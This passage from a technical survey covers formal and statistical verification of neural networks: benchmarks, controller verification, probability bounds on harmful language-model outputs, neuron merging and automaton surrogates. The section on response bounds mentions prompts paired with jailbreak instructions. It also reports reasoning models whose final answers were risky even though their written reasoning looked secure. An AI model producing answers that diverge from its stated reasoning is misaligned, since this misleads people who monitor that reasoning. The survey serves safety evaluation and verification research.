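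The transformer benchmark uses deliberately shallow and narrow networks, with batch normalisation in place of the usual layer normalisation. Even so, α,β-CROWN failed to resolve 77 of the 200 queries within the 100-second limit. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Nobody has contradicted these proofs, but the benchmark excludes images on which a strong attack succeeded, so it is unlikely to expose a false one. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

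### Controllers that act repeatedly

A controller's decisions change the machine's state, which becomes the controller's next input. A verifier has to bound the controller's output, bound the machine's motion until the next decision, and use the resulting set of states as the next input region. Any looseness in these bounds carries over to the next step.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition on such systems, with four tools, 12 benchmarks and no ranking. The controllers are small:

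| System | Controller | Property | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | five layers of 20 neurons | keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | 50 |
| Simple car model | one hidden layer of 500 neurons | reaches a target region within 10 seconds | 50 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | three hidden layers of 20 neurons | reaches a target region within 5 seconds | 10 |

In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front suddenly brakes. The gap between the cars must stay at least 10 + 1.4·v, where v is the following car's speed, so at a speed of 30 the limit is 52. The benchmarks' starting regions are small. For example, the first coordinate in the simple-car benchmark starts between 9.5 and 9.55.

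The competition uses differential equations to describe motion, so the tools must bound the solutions of those equations as well as the network's outputs. One tool, immrax, models the controller as adjusting its output continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its proofs apply to a slightly different system from the one in the benchmark.

### Why language models are out of reach

A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times as large as VGG16 and nearly a million times as large as the competition's transformers. Size is only one obstacle. A prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), so the natural input region is a set of separate prompts instead of a box. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. Every attention layer also adds error to the bounds.

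The output is also harder to describe. The model runs once for each token it generates, with its earlier tokens as part of the input. It usually samples the next token from the probabilities it has computed, and the response has no fixed length. A property of the response therefore concerns a long chain of runs with many possible outcomes.

Researchers have made progress by fixing the prompt and proving bounds on the probability of a bad response. Running the model gives the probability of each next token directly, so they don't have to bound the network's outputs over a region of inputs.

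### Bounds on the probability of a good response

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute limits on the probability P that a response satisfies a test oracle. Their method explores the tree of possible responses:

1. Start with an empty response, which has probability 1.
2. Pick the most probable response that is still unresolved.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model once and add every possible next token, each with its probability.
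4. If it is complete, use the oracle to label it acceptable or unacceptable.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when every unresolved response has a probability of at most ε or the budget runs out.

At any moment, P lies between these limits:

(total probability of acceptable responses found) ≤ P ≤ 1 − (total probability of unacceptable responses found)

Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.6 and the unacceptable ones 0.25. The remaining 0.15 is unresolved, so P is between 0.6 and 0.75. If the developer requires P to be at least 0.9, the prompt already fails.

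Expanding the most probable incomplete response first is the best possible order, because any method that works to tolerance ε has to expand every incomplete response with a probability above ε, and this order expands no others. The probabilities of all incomplete responses of one length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. If responses have at most L tokens, the search needs at most L/ε runs of the model. For L = 32 and ε = 0.001 that limit is 32,000, but Wadhwa and colleagues set a budget of 2,500 runs and usually needed far fewer.

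They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. The table shows the results for 300 toxicity prompts. A prompt is "risky" if P is provably below 0.9 and "safe" if P is provably at least 0.9. The last column shows how many prompts were left undecided by a method that sums the probabilities of randomly sampled responses.

| Model | Average limits on P | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Undecided with sampling |
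|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.684–0.908 | 54 | 142 | 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031–0.317 | 281 | 1 | 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004–0.394 | 262 | 0 | 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.566–0.786 | 93 | 74 | 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022–0.237 | 279 | 1 | 20 | 266 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. The researchers combined requests likely to produce toxic text with instructions designed to break the model's safeguards, so the high risk figures do not describe ordinary use.

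The same method can test whether a reasoning model's answer matches its written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two models and computed limits for the answers that could follow. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, which a person reading only the reasoning would have missed.

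These limits hold for one prompt, one set of weights and one way of sampling tokens. Responses were at most 16 tokens long in the email task and 32 in the others, and the number of possible responses grows quickly with length. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the oracle is. For toxicity, the oracle is another neural network, so the limits apply to text that network scores as toxic. Conclusions about a whole population of prompts are based on a sample, so their guarantee is statistical. In the email task, at least 42% of the prompts in the population are risky for every model, with 95% confidence.

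### Bounds on rare harmful responses

Sampling gives little information about very rare responses. If n samples contain no harmful response, the standard 95% upper limit on the probability of harm is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Even a million harmless samples reduce this limit only to about 3.7 in a million, and the lower limit stays at zero.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, raise the lower limit by searching directly for harmful responses. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt and use the difference between the model's average internal values for the two groups as a direction associated with harm. The search favours partial responses that are probable and close to that direction. Every continuation of a harmful partial response also counts as harmful, so the search adds the partial response's full probability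 to the total.

The search adds only responses that the oracle has labelled harmful, so the total is a valid lower limit even if the direction guides the search badly, though the limit is then less useful.

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for help with making an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling placed the probability of a harmful response between 0 and 5.2%. The search proved a lower bound of 4 × 10^−7, or about one response in 2.4 million. The remaining range still spans five orders of magnitude. The oracle was also crude, since it labelled a response harmful if it contained any of three listed terms.

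A lower limit on harm can show that a model is unsafe for a prompt, but not that it is safe. The upper limits in this work come from sampling and hold only with 95% confidence. Wadhwa and colleagues' method gives guaranteed lower and upper limits, but it cannot show that the probability of harm is smaller than the share of probability still unresolved.

Bounded model checking, a method from ordinary software verification, examines every behaviour up to a fixed length. For a language model, this would mean setting ε to zero and resolving every response of up to L tokens, which would give P exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^160 sequences of 32 tokens, so a complete check is feasible only for very short responses or a very restricted vocabulary. The check would also miss anything the model writes after the first L tokens.

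### The five families compared

The table compares the five families of methods, each used on its own. Most of the leading verifiers combine the last two, using bounds to settle most cases and splits to settle the rest. When a network is too hard for all five, an engineer may be able to analyse a smaller or learned surrogate instead.

| Family | Guarantee | Main cost | Supported networks |
|---|---|---|---|
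| Differential testing | If the input has only one right answer, a disagreement proves that at least one network is wrong. Agreement proves nothing. | Finding or training a second, sufficiently different network | Any network that engineers can run, including large language models |
| Mutation testing | The tests detect the planted faults. | Training and running many mutants | Any in principle, but mostly small networks when each mutant needs retraining |
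| Concolic testing | Each reported change of output is real. Finding none proves nothing unless the search covers every path exactly. | One solver query for each new path | Image classifiers with up to 15 million parameters when one input varies, and transformers with under 400,000 |
| SMT and integer programming | Given enough time and exact arithmetic, the answer is always "proved" or "violated". | Case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons | ReLU and other piecewise linear networks, including some with over 100,000 ReLUs |
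| Abstract interpretation | "Proved" is reliable if every step is sound. "Unknown" means nothing either way. | Loose bounds, especially in deep networks and large regions | Most types of layer, including attention, but the bounds are often too loose to prove anything about large networks |

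## Proving the property on a smaller network

When a network is too hard to verify, an engineer can try to build a smaller one whose output is never below the original's. If N is the original and M the smaller network, the requirement is:

N(x) ≤ M(x) for every input x in the region

If the smaller network M's output is at least as large as the original network N's for every input, a proof that M's output never exceeds a limit also proves that N's never does. Ordinary compression methods, such as deleting small weights, don't guarantee this inequality, so a proof about the compressed network doesn't apply to the original.

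In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) build M by merging neurons. Their method requires a network with one output and a property that sets an upper limit on it, but adding a few neurons can bring other conditions into this form. For instance, "y2 > y1 or y2 > y3" holds exactly when ReLU(y2 − y1) + ReLU(y2 − y3) is above zero.

### The merging rule

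A merge must never lower the output, so the method first sorts the hidden neurons by how they affect the output. A neuron is increasing if raising its value raises the output, and decreasing if lowering its value raises the output. Many neurons have both effects, through different connections to later layers. The method replaces such a neuron with copies and divides the outgoing weights among them, so that each copy has only one effect. It also separates positive outgoing weights from negative ones, so one neuron can become four. An ACAS Xu network, which has 300 hidden neurons, can grow to 1,200 before merging starts.

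Two increasing neurons of the same kind in the same layer merge into one as follows:

- Each incoming weight is the larger of the two original weights, and so is the bias.
- Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

For decreasing neurons, the rule takes the smaller incoming weights instead.

The rule works if the values entering the layer are never negative. A larger weight then gives a larger product, so the merged neuron's value is at least as high as that of either original. Summing the outgoing weights has the same effect as raising both original neurons to this value, and since both are increasing, the output can't fall. If an incoming value is negative, the larger weight gives a smaller product and the argument fails. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the condition holds for every hidden layer except possibly the first, which receives the network's inputs.

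Both neurons in the example network are increasing, and merging them directly gives 2·ReLU(x1 + x2). On the strip where x2 lies between −1 and −0.5, this never exceeds 1, so a verifier would wrongly conclude that f ≤ 1.5 there, even though f(1, −0.5) = 2.

Shifting the inputs solves the problem. Let x1′ = x1 + 1 and x2′ = x2 + 1, so that both lie between 0 and 2. The network becomes:

f = ReLU(x1′ + x2′ − 2) + ReLU(x1′ − x2′)

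The larger weights are 1 and 1, the larger bias is 0, and the outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network is 2·ReLU(x1′ + x2′). Its maximum is 8, while the true maximum of f is 2. The merge is sound, but its bound is too loose to prove "f ≤ 2.5". Even plain intervals give a tighter bound of 4. The merged bound is loose because the merged neuron combines the first neuron's weight on x2′ with the second neuron's bias.

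### Undoing merges that lose the property

If the merged network breaks the limit, the original may still satisfy it. Counterexample-guided refinement deals with this in a loop:

1. Merge neurons to get a smaller network.
2. Run a verifier on it. If the verifier proves the property, stop.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run the original network on it. If the original also breaks the limit, report a violation.
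4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Undo one or more merges and return to step 2.

The loop ends if each call to the verifier does, because there are finitely many merges to undo. In the worst case, it undoes them all and returns to the original network.

For "f ≤ 2.5", the verifier might return the point (1, 1), where the merged network outputs 8 but f is 2. Undoing the only merge restores the original network, so the next round verifies that network and the first round was wasted. For "f ≤ 1.5", the same point is a real counterexample, so the loop stops after one round.

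In a larger network, it matters which merge is undone. Elboher and colleagues look for the original neuron that differs most from its merged replacement. They score each neuron by multiplying the difference in an incoming weight by the difference in value. Suppose three merged neurons have weights 1, 4 and 2 on an input that equals 1, and their other inputs are 0. The merged neuron has weight 4 and value 4, so the scores are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 and 2 × 2 = 4. The method separates the first neuron from the group because it has the highest score.

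### How much time merging saves

Elboher and colleagues added their method to Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu with a 20-hour limit. The median times include only the time the solver spent on queries that both versions solved.

| Queries | Solved by Marabou | Solved with merging | Median time, Marabou | Median time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 about distant intruders | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
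| 900 about local robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

Merging made the typical robustness query hundreds of times faster but left more queries unsolved. In the first row, the final networks used to settle the queries averaged 385 neurons, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the originals. Refinement had undone so many merges that copying neurons added more than the remaining merges removed.

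*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reduces this overhead by showing that two copies of each neuron are enough. Its tool, NARv, can also freeze a neuron instead of merging it. Freezing replaces an increasing neuron with its upper limit, a constant that the next layer's biases can absorb. In the example network, freezing the second neuron at 2 leaves ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2, whose maximum is 4. That is half the limit from merging, but still too high to prove "f ≤ 2.5".

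The table compares NARv, using Marabou as its verifier, with Marabou alone. The digit classifier has 512 hidden neurons and the photograph classifier has 600. Each query had a 10-hour limit.

| Network and radius | Solved by Marabou | Solved by NARv | Mean time, Marabou | Mean time, NARv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.02 | 25 of 25 | 25 | 60 s | 100 s |
| Digits, 0.03 | 22 of 25 | 25 | 7,085 s | 972 s |
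| Digits, 0.05 | 7 of 25 | 20 | 28,465 s | 8,057 s |
| Photographs, 0.001 | 12 of 12 | 12 | 8,824 s | 1,582 s |
| Photographs, 0.004 | 0 of 12 | 7 | 36,000 s | 15,201 s |

NARv was slower on the easiest queries and much faster on the rest. Liu and colleagues got similar gains with another exact solver, Planet. They did not try verifiers based on abstract interpretation, so the table doesn't show whether merging would help the fastest current tools.

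The reduction in size was small. On ACAS Xu robustness queries, NARv's final networks averaged between 210 and 271 hidden neurons, depending on the radius, a reduction of at most 30% from the original 300. When Liu and colleagues ran the earlier tool on the same queries, its final networks averaged 684 to 887. Elboher and colleagues had reported an average of 104 neurons on robustness queries, but with a larger radius and a much longer time limit.

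### Raising the limit as well

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, point out that repeated refinement can take longer than verifying the original network directly. They try to avoid spurious counterexamples by changing the property along with the network. In their example, the original network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) for x between 20 and 21, so its output is at most 714. The merged network, 7·ReLU(10x), outputs between 1,400 and 1,470, which is too high to prove that the original stays below 800. But the merged output always exceeds the original by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686, so the original stays below 800 if the merged network stays below 800 + 686 = 1,486. The merged network's maximum of 1,470 meets this limit.

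With this change, the tool finished 2,674 queries about ACAS Xu and digit classifiers, compared with 1,618 without it. It finished fewer queries on one of the three digit classifiers.

However, the calculation in the example starts from an upper bound of 714 on the original network's output, which already proves the property without any merging. This bound is sufficient whenever a raised limit leads to a proof. If u is the upper bound on the original network's output, l the lower bound on the merged network's output and c the limit, the raised limit is c + l − u. The merged network's output is never below l, so it can stay within the raised limit only if u ≤ c. Much of the gain on true properties may therefore come from computing bounds on the original network, which a verifier could do first.

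### Weights that are ranges

Merging can also keep a range of weights instead of choosing the largest. In the example network, the merged neuron becomes 2·ReLU(x1 + w·x2), where w can be any value from −1 to 1. For every input, some value of w makes this equal to f, so the set of possible outputs always contains the true one. This method doesn't require shifting the inputs, and it gives an upper limit of 4 on the output.

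Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, give conditions on the activation function under which this approach is sound, and ways to adapt it for common functions that don't meet them. The earlier interval method is sound for ReLU but can fail for leaky ReLU, whose outputs can be negative. Suppose two neurons output 1 and −0.5 and feed two different outputs with weight 1, so the outputs have opposite signs. If the neurons are merged, both outputs are computed from one value using nonnegative weights, so they can't have opposite signs and the merged network misses the true result. Sotoudeh and Thakur also allow the weights to be described more precisely than by ranges, such as by limits on the sum or difference of two weights.

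### Merging neurons that behave alike

The methods described so far use only weights and bounds. In *DeepAbstract*, Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) instead merge neurons that behave similarly on sample inputs. They record each neuron's outputs on the samples and use k-means clustering to group neurons with similar outputs. They then replace each group with one of its neurons, which keeps its incoming weights and takes on the sum of the group's outgoing weights.

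In the example network, the two neurons have equal outputs whenever x2 = 0. If all the samples lie on that line, the method could merge them into 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), which matches f on every sample. But at (1, 1) the merged network gives 4 and at (1, −1) it gives 0, while f is 2 at both points. Because the merged output can fall below the original's, a proof carries back only with a limit on the error. Ashok and colleagues compute one layer by layer:

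|error in next layer| ≤ |W · (error in this layer)| + (distance of each neuron from its group's representative)

They measure the distances on the samples. In the example, these distances are all 0, although the networks differ by 2 at (1, −1). The result is therefore a guarantee for a whole region only if the distances also hold between the samples.

Ashok and colleagues tried to transfer robustness proofs from a smaller network to the original, a digit classifier with 1,800 hidden neurons. They used 200 images and the bounding method DeepPoly.

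| Neurons removed | Images with a proof for the original | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 48 min |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

In the last row, removing slightly more neurons saved almost no time. DeepPoly still proved the smaller network robust on 196 images, but the error limit was too large for any of those proofs to apply to the original network.

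The method can remove many more neurons if proofs about the smaller network don't have to hold for the original. It removed 61.7% of the neurons from a classifier with 6,000 hidden neurons, and accuracy fell by 0.01%. DeepPoly verified the smaller network in under 21 minutes but timed out on the original after an hour. An engineer could deploy the smaller network instead, and the proof would apply to it directly.

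Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, replace a neuron with a weighted sum of several others, which fits its behaviour better than a single representative. On digit classifiers with 400 or more neurons, they could remove 80% without a significant loss of accuracy. Their limit on the error in a network with L layers is:

b·(a^(L−1) − 1)/(a − 1)

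The value of a depends on the size of the weights, and b depends on both the size of the weights and how badly the sums fit. If a is 3 and there are six layers, the bound is 121 times b. Chau and colleagues describe the bound as still not very practical, although the errors they measured on new data were mostly much smaller than those on the data used for merging.

### Merging for one region at a time

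Many neurons that behave differently in general have nearly constant outputs within a small input region. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, use this to soundly reduce networks with any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. They compute an interval for each neuron's output, remove neurons whose intervals are narrow and close together, and add those intervals, multiplied by the outgoing weights, to the next layer's biases. The biases become intervals that cover everything the removed neurons could have contributed.

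The verifier CORA does this layer by layer as it bounds the outputs. It starts with a very small network and keeps more neurons if the proof fails. The reduced network is valid only within the input region it was built for, so a search that splits that region can reuse it on each part. The method also suits images, because neighbouring pixels often have similar values. In one photograph of a truck, all 3,072 colour values fitted into 21 groups.

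On three digit classifiers from the annual competition, only 5–15% of the neurons remained on average at a radius of 0.01, and CORA still verified all the images. The next table shows results for two other digit classifiers, each with six layers of 200 neurons, at a radius of 0.005. The tolerance is how much a removed neuron's output may differ from the group's value.

| Activation | Tolerance | Neurons left | Proofs kept |
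|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0001 | 56% | 100% |
| ReLU | 0.1 | 55% | 76% |
| Sigmoid | 0.0001 | 64% | 100% |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 37% | 99% |
| Sigmoid | 0.1 | 24% | 69% |

Increasing the tolerance a thousandfold for the ReLU network removed almost no additional neurons, but a quarter of the proofs no longer succeeded. Nearly all the removed neurons must therefore have been off, or almost off, throughout the region. Removing them reduces the arithmetic when CORA passes shapes through the layers, but it avoids few case splits, because stable neurons need none. The remaining neurons include the unstable ones, and removing those loosens the bounds because their outputs vary more. Fewer neurons can be removed when the region is larger. At the smallest tolerance, 29% of the ReLU neurons remained at a radius of 0.001 and 56% at 0.005.

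Merging neurons has only modestly increased the size of the networks that can be verified, partly because after a coarse merge the smaller network no longer satisfies the property, and the merges that preserve it mostly remove neurons that were already easy to handle. α,β-CROWN has verified much larger networks, with millions of parameters, by bounding and splitting the full network.

Recent work has applied merging to other tasks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses it to find input features that are sufficient to guarantee a network's answer. The paper proves that features sufficient for the merged network are also sufficient for the original. Elboher and colleagues also use CORA's merging in the two-part certificates they proposed in 2025.

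## Learning a surrogate model and reasoning about it

Merging neurons produces a smaller network related to the original by an inequality, but preserving that inequality limits how small the network can get. A learned surrogate doesn't have to satisfy it. An engineer runs the network on many inputs, fits a much simpler model to its outputs, and proves properties of the simpler model. This model can be small enough to check completely, but the way it is built doesn't guarantee that it agrees with the network.

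### The argument for surrogates

The case for learning a surrogate has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests cannot show that a network has no failures.
2. Exact proofs take too much computation.
3. Computed bounds are too loose to settle questions about large networks.
4. Verifiers support only some kinds of network.
5. A proof does not explain how the network works.
6. Therefore, engineers should analyse a simpler model that behaves like the network.

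The premise about tests is true, although random tests do support statistical claims.

The computation needed to verify a network depends on whether the verifier can read the weights. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every possible input. For strings of up to n tokens, the number of inputs grows exponentially with n. A verifier that reads the weights can settle many inputs at once, as α,β-CROWN has done for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The computation required is therefore a strong reason to use a surrogate for language models and a weaker one for image classifiers. Loose bounds are also a stronger reason for language models, since case splits and certified training can often tighten the bounds for classifiers.

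Limited verifier support is a more serious problem for networks that read sequences. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* that verifiers for these networks usually fix the input length in advance, so they cannot find a counterexample that is longer or shorter than the original sequence.

A surrogate can also explain a network, but only if the surrogate is small enough to read. An engineer who just needs a guarantee may not need an explanation.

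Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion follows only if there is a simple model that behaves nearly the same as the network, a learning method can find it, and showing that the two agree takes less work than proving the property directly.

Engineers can avoid the need for a surrogate by training a Transformer Program, a transformer with a restricted design that lets them extract the learned computation as Python code. The code is the model itself, so nobody has to measure how well the two match. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports that a formal verifier found counterexamples in programs with perfect accuracy on sampled tests. On one task, retraining with extra examples produced models that answered every input in the checked range correctly. Transformer Programs don't help with networks already trained in the ordinary way.

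### Learning an automaton by asking questions

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. A finite automaton works in the same way but has a fixed, finite set of states. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, learn an automaton from a trained network with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on two kinds of question:

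- A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given string.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton accepts the same strings as the network. If it doesn't, the answer must include a string on which they differ.

Suppose a network has learned to accept strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. L* starts with the empty string and tries each letter after it:

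| String | Network's answer | What L* concludes |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | this is the starting state |
| a | reject | this is a new state |
| b | accept | same state as the empty string |
| aa | accept | same state as the empty string |
| ab | reject | same state as "a" |

After five runs of the network, L* has an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd". Reading an `a` switches between them, reading a `b` changes nothing, and the automaton accepts the strings that leave it in "even".

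Now suppose the network has a fault and rejects every string that contains two b's in a row. All five answers stay the same, so L* proposes the same automaton. Only an equivalence query can reveal the fault, for example by returning "bb", which the automaton accepts and the network rejects. L* then tests each string in its table with a b added to the end. The network accepts "b" but rejects "bb", so L* can now distinguish the empty string from "b" and gives "b" its own state. After more counterexamples, L* reaches the five states it needs to describe the faulty network exactly.

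Membership queries are easy, since they only require running the network. Nobody has a practical way to answer equivalence queries exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer. They divide the network's possible states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second automaton. They then compare the two automata:

1. Start with all the network's states in one region.
2. Explore both automata together until they conflict.
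3. Run the network on the strings involved in the conflict.
4. If the network contradicts the L* automaton, return that string as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it and start again from step 2.

With a single region, the second automaton cannot distinguish the empty string from "a". The network accepts one and rejects the other, so the L* automaton is right and the region has to be split. The search ends when the two automata agree, but Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that both may still differ from the network.

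### What extraction recovered and where it failed

Weiss and colleagues first tried the method on the Tomita languages, seven small languages over two symbols often used as a benchmark. It recovered all seven, each in under 2 seconds. Of 54 further experiments with randomly generated languages, 36 ended with exactly the language the network had been trained on. One stopped too early, with a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

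No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth, because it would need a separate state for each depth. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on examples nested up to 11 deep. The extracted automata handled nesting up to depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the counterexamples came from random sampling instead of their own search, the automata reached only depth 2 or 3. Their search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings.

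A network for recognising simple email addresses had also scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search took under 2 seconds to find that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the automaton was useless as a surrogate. After about three minutes it had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, distinguish a surrogate's accuracy, which compares its answers with the correct ones, from its fidelity, which compares them with the network's:

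fidelity = (test inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same label) / (all test inputs)

An engineer can learn little about a network from a proof about its surrogate unless the surrogate has high fidelity to the network. High accuracy can even be misleading. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which extracted rules classified long sequences more accurately than the networks they came from, so a proof about those rules would describe a more accurate system than the one in use.

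The two measures can differ widely for transformers. A transformer has no state that it updates after each symbol, so Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, train a recurrent network to imitate it and then apply L* to the recurrent network. The table shows some of their results.

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Automaton's fidelity to the transformer |
|---|---|---|
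| Tomita 4: no three 0s in a row | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.17% | 97.31% |
| Parity | 50.13% | 99.63% |
| Tomita 5: even numbers of both 0s and 1s | 53.13% | 75.69% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.83% | 69.11% |

In the parity task, as in the worked example, the right answer depends on whether a count is even or odd. The transformer did no better than chance, yet the automaton matched the transformer's answers almost perfectly. The recurrent imitation agreed with the transformer only 49.94% of the time, so the automaton cannot have been a faithful copy of the imitation. The transformer may have given nearly every string the same label, which a very simple automaton could match. The high fidelity would then be little evidence of how well the extraction method works.

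For the last two languages, the automaton disagreed with the transformer on about 24% and 31% of the strings, too many for a proof about the automaton to be good evidence about the transformer. The automata for languages that the transformers failed to learn also had around 30 states, although fewer than 10 are typically enough to define those languages.

Another approach is to cluster a recurrent network's states, on the assumption that nearby states play the same role. Muškardin and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,350 networks trained on languages with known automata and found that it held in most cases, especially for well-trained networks. Earlier researchers had warned that clustering loses information and becomes unstable on longer sequences.

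### Checking the property while learning

Weiss and colleagues learn the automaton, which an engineer can analyse afterwards. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) instead checks the property at every step of learning. The property is an automaton that accepts every permitted string, and the network must not accept any others.

1. Use L* to propose an automaton for the network.
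2. Check whether the proposed automaton accepts any forbidden string.
3. If it does, run the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, report a violation. If not, give the string to L* as a counterexample and return to step 1.
4. If the proposed automaton accepts no forbidden string, run the network on random strings. If it accepts one that the automaton rejects, give that string to L* and return to step 1.
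5. If the random strings reveal no such difference, report that the network satisfies the property.

Step 2 is model checking, which exhaustively searches an automaton's behaviour. Suppose the property is that the network accepts no string with exactly one a. The model checker tracks the state of the two-state automaton ("even" or "odd") and the number of a's so far (none, one, or more than one). Only four combinations can occur: even with none, odd with one, even with more than one, and odd with more than one. None of these pairs the accepting state, "even", with exactly one a, so the automaton satisfies the property for strings of every length.

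Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this method with plain random testing and with extracting a complete automaton before checking it. They used 138 queries about networks trained on random languages, with a 10-minute limit per query.

| Method | Mean time (s) | Queries with a violation found | Mean length of counterexample | Mean number of network runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
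| Extract, then check | 444 | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was the fastest and its counterexamples were short, but random testing found more violations. In at least 13 queries, random testing found a violation that the property-directed method missed.

The automaton can also help find many failures related to one already found. In one case, a network wrongly accepted "abcee", and the letters "abce" formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings. They found such loops for 81 of the 109 violations.

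A surrogate can help find failures even if it approximates the network poorly. Khmelnitsky and colleagues also tested seven networks that recognise chains of contact between people, to trace infections. In all seven, the method found a violation with an automaton of only two states, far too few to describe the network. Random testing found violations just as fast, but its counterexamples averaged 13 contacts, compared with 2 for the surrogate method.

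### What carries back to the network

A counterexample found using the surrogate is real if running the network on it also violates the property, even if the surrogate is inaccurate. A proof about the surrogate applies to the network only on inputs where the two agree, and random sampling can only estimate how common those inputs are.

Suppose the network accepts at least a share ε of strings that the automaton rejects. The chance that k random strings include none of them is at most (1 − ε)^k, which is less than e^(−εk). The method may run this check several times, so it allows half of the total error probability γ for the first check, a quarter for the second, and so on. After m earlier checks, the number of strings needed is:

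k = (1/ε) · (ln(1/γ) + (m + 1)·ln 2)

With ε = 1% and 95% confidence (γ = 5%), the first check needs 100 × (2.996 + 0.693) ≈ 369 strings, and the second needs about 439. If no string reveals a difference, the engineer can be 95% confident that the network violates the property on less than 1% of random strings.

This guarantee depends on how the strings are drawn. At each step, Khmelnitsky and colleagues either stop with a fixed probability or add a random letter. With five letters and a 10% stopping probability, the strings average nine letters, and only about 3 in 100,000 have 100 or more. All the failures made by repeating "abce" have a combined probability of about 2 in 100,000, even though there are infinitely many of them. A check with 369 random strings has a 99% chance of missing them all.

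An attacker can choose those strings, so the 1% limit does not bound the failure rate under attack. An engineer can reduce ε, but the number of strings needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. With a limit of one in a million, the first check would take about 3.7 million runs.

### Automata that remember numbers

Finite automata work with a fixed set of symbols, whereas prices and sensor readings can take any value. Hong and colleagues use register automata, which can store a few values and compare later ones with them. For example, one register is enough to recognise strictly increasing sequences. The automaton stores each value and rejects the sequence if the next value is not larger.

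Hong and colleagues also check robustness, that is, whether a small change to a sequence can alter the automaton's answer. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3 is strictly increasing and stays so if its last value changes by less than 1. Only finitely many values need to be considered, so their checker can treat this as a shortest-path problem. For a fixed number of registers, the running time is polynomial in the size of the automaton and the length of the sequence.

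The tool RAExc learns an automaton from a network's outputs, then compares the two on 600 new samples and allows at most 30 disagreements. If the automaton passes, it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs from the same distribution as the samples, with 95% confidence. RAExc also checks the automaton's robustness around the samples where the two agree. If it finds a change to a sample that alters the automaton's output, it tries the same change on the network.

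The confidence figure applies to one round of checking, and RAExc can run up to ten. With ten chances to pass, the guaranteed confidence falls to 50%. Restoring it to 95% would take about 460 extra samples per round.

Hong and colleagues ran RAExc on two kinds of classifier, recurrent and transformer-based, using 19 tasks and five ways of measuring change. Of the 190 runs, 38 ended with an accepted automaton, 142 found a change that altered the network's answer, and 10 were inconclusive. The conclusive runs also discarded 1,837 changes that affected only the automaton, which would have been false alarms if reported without testing them on the network.

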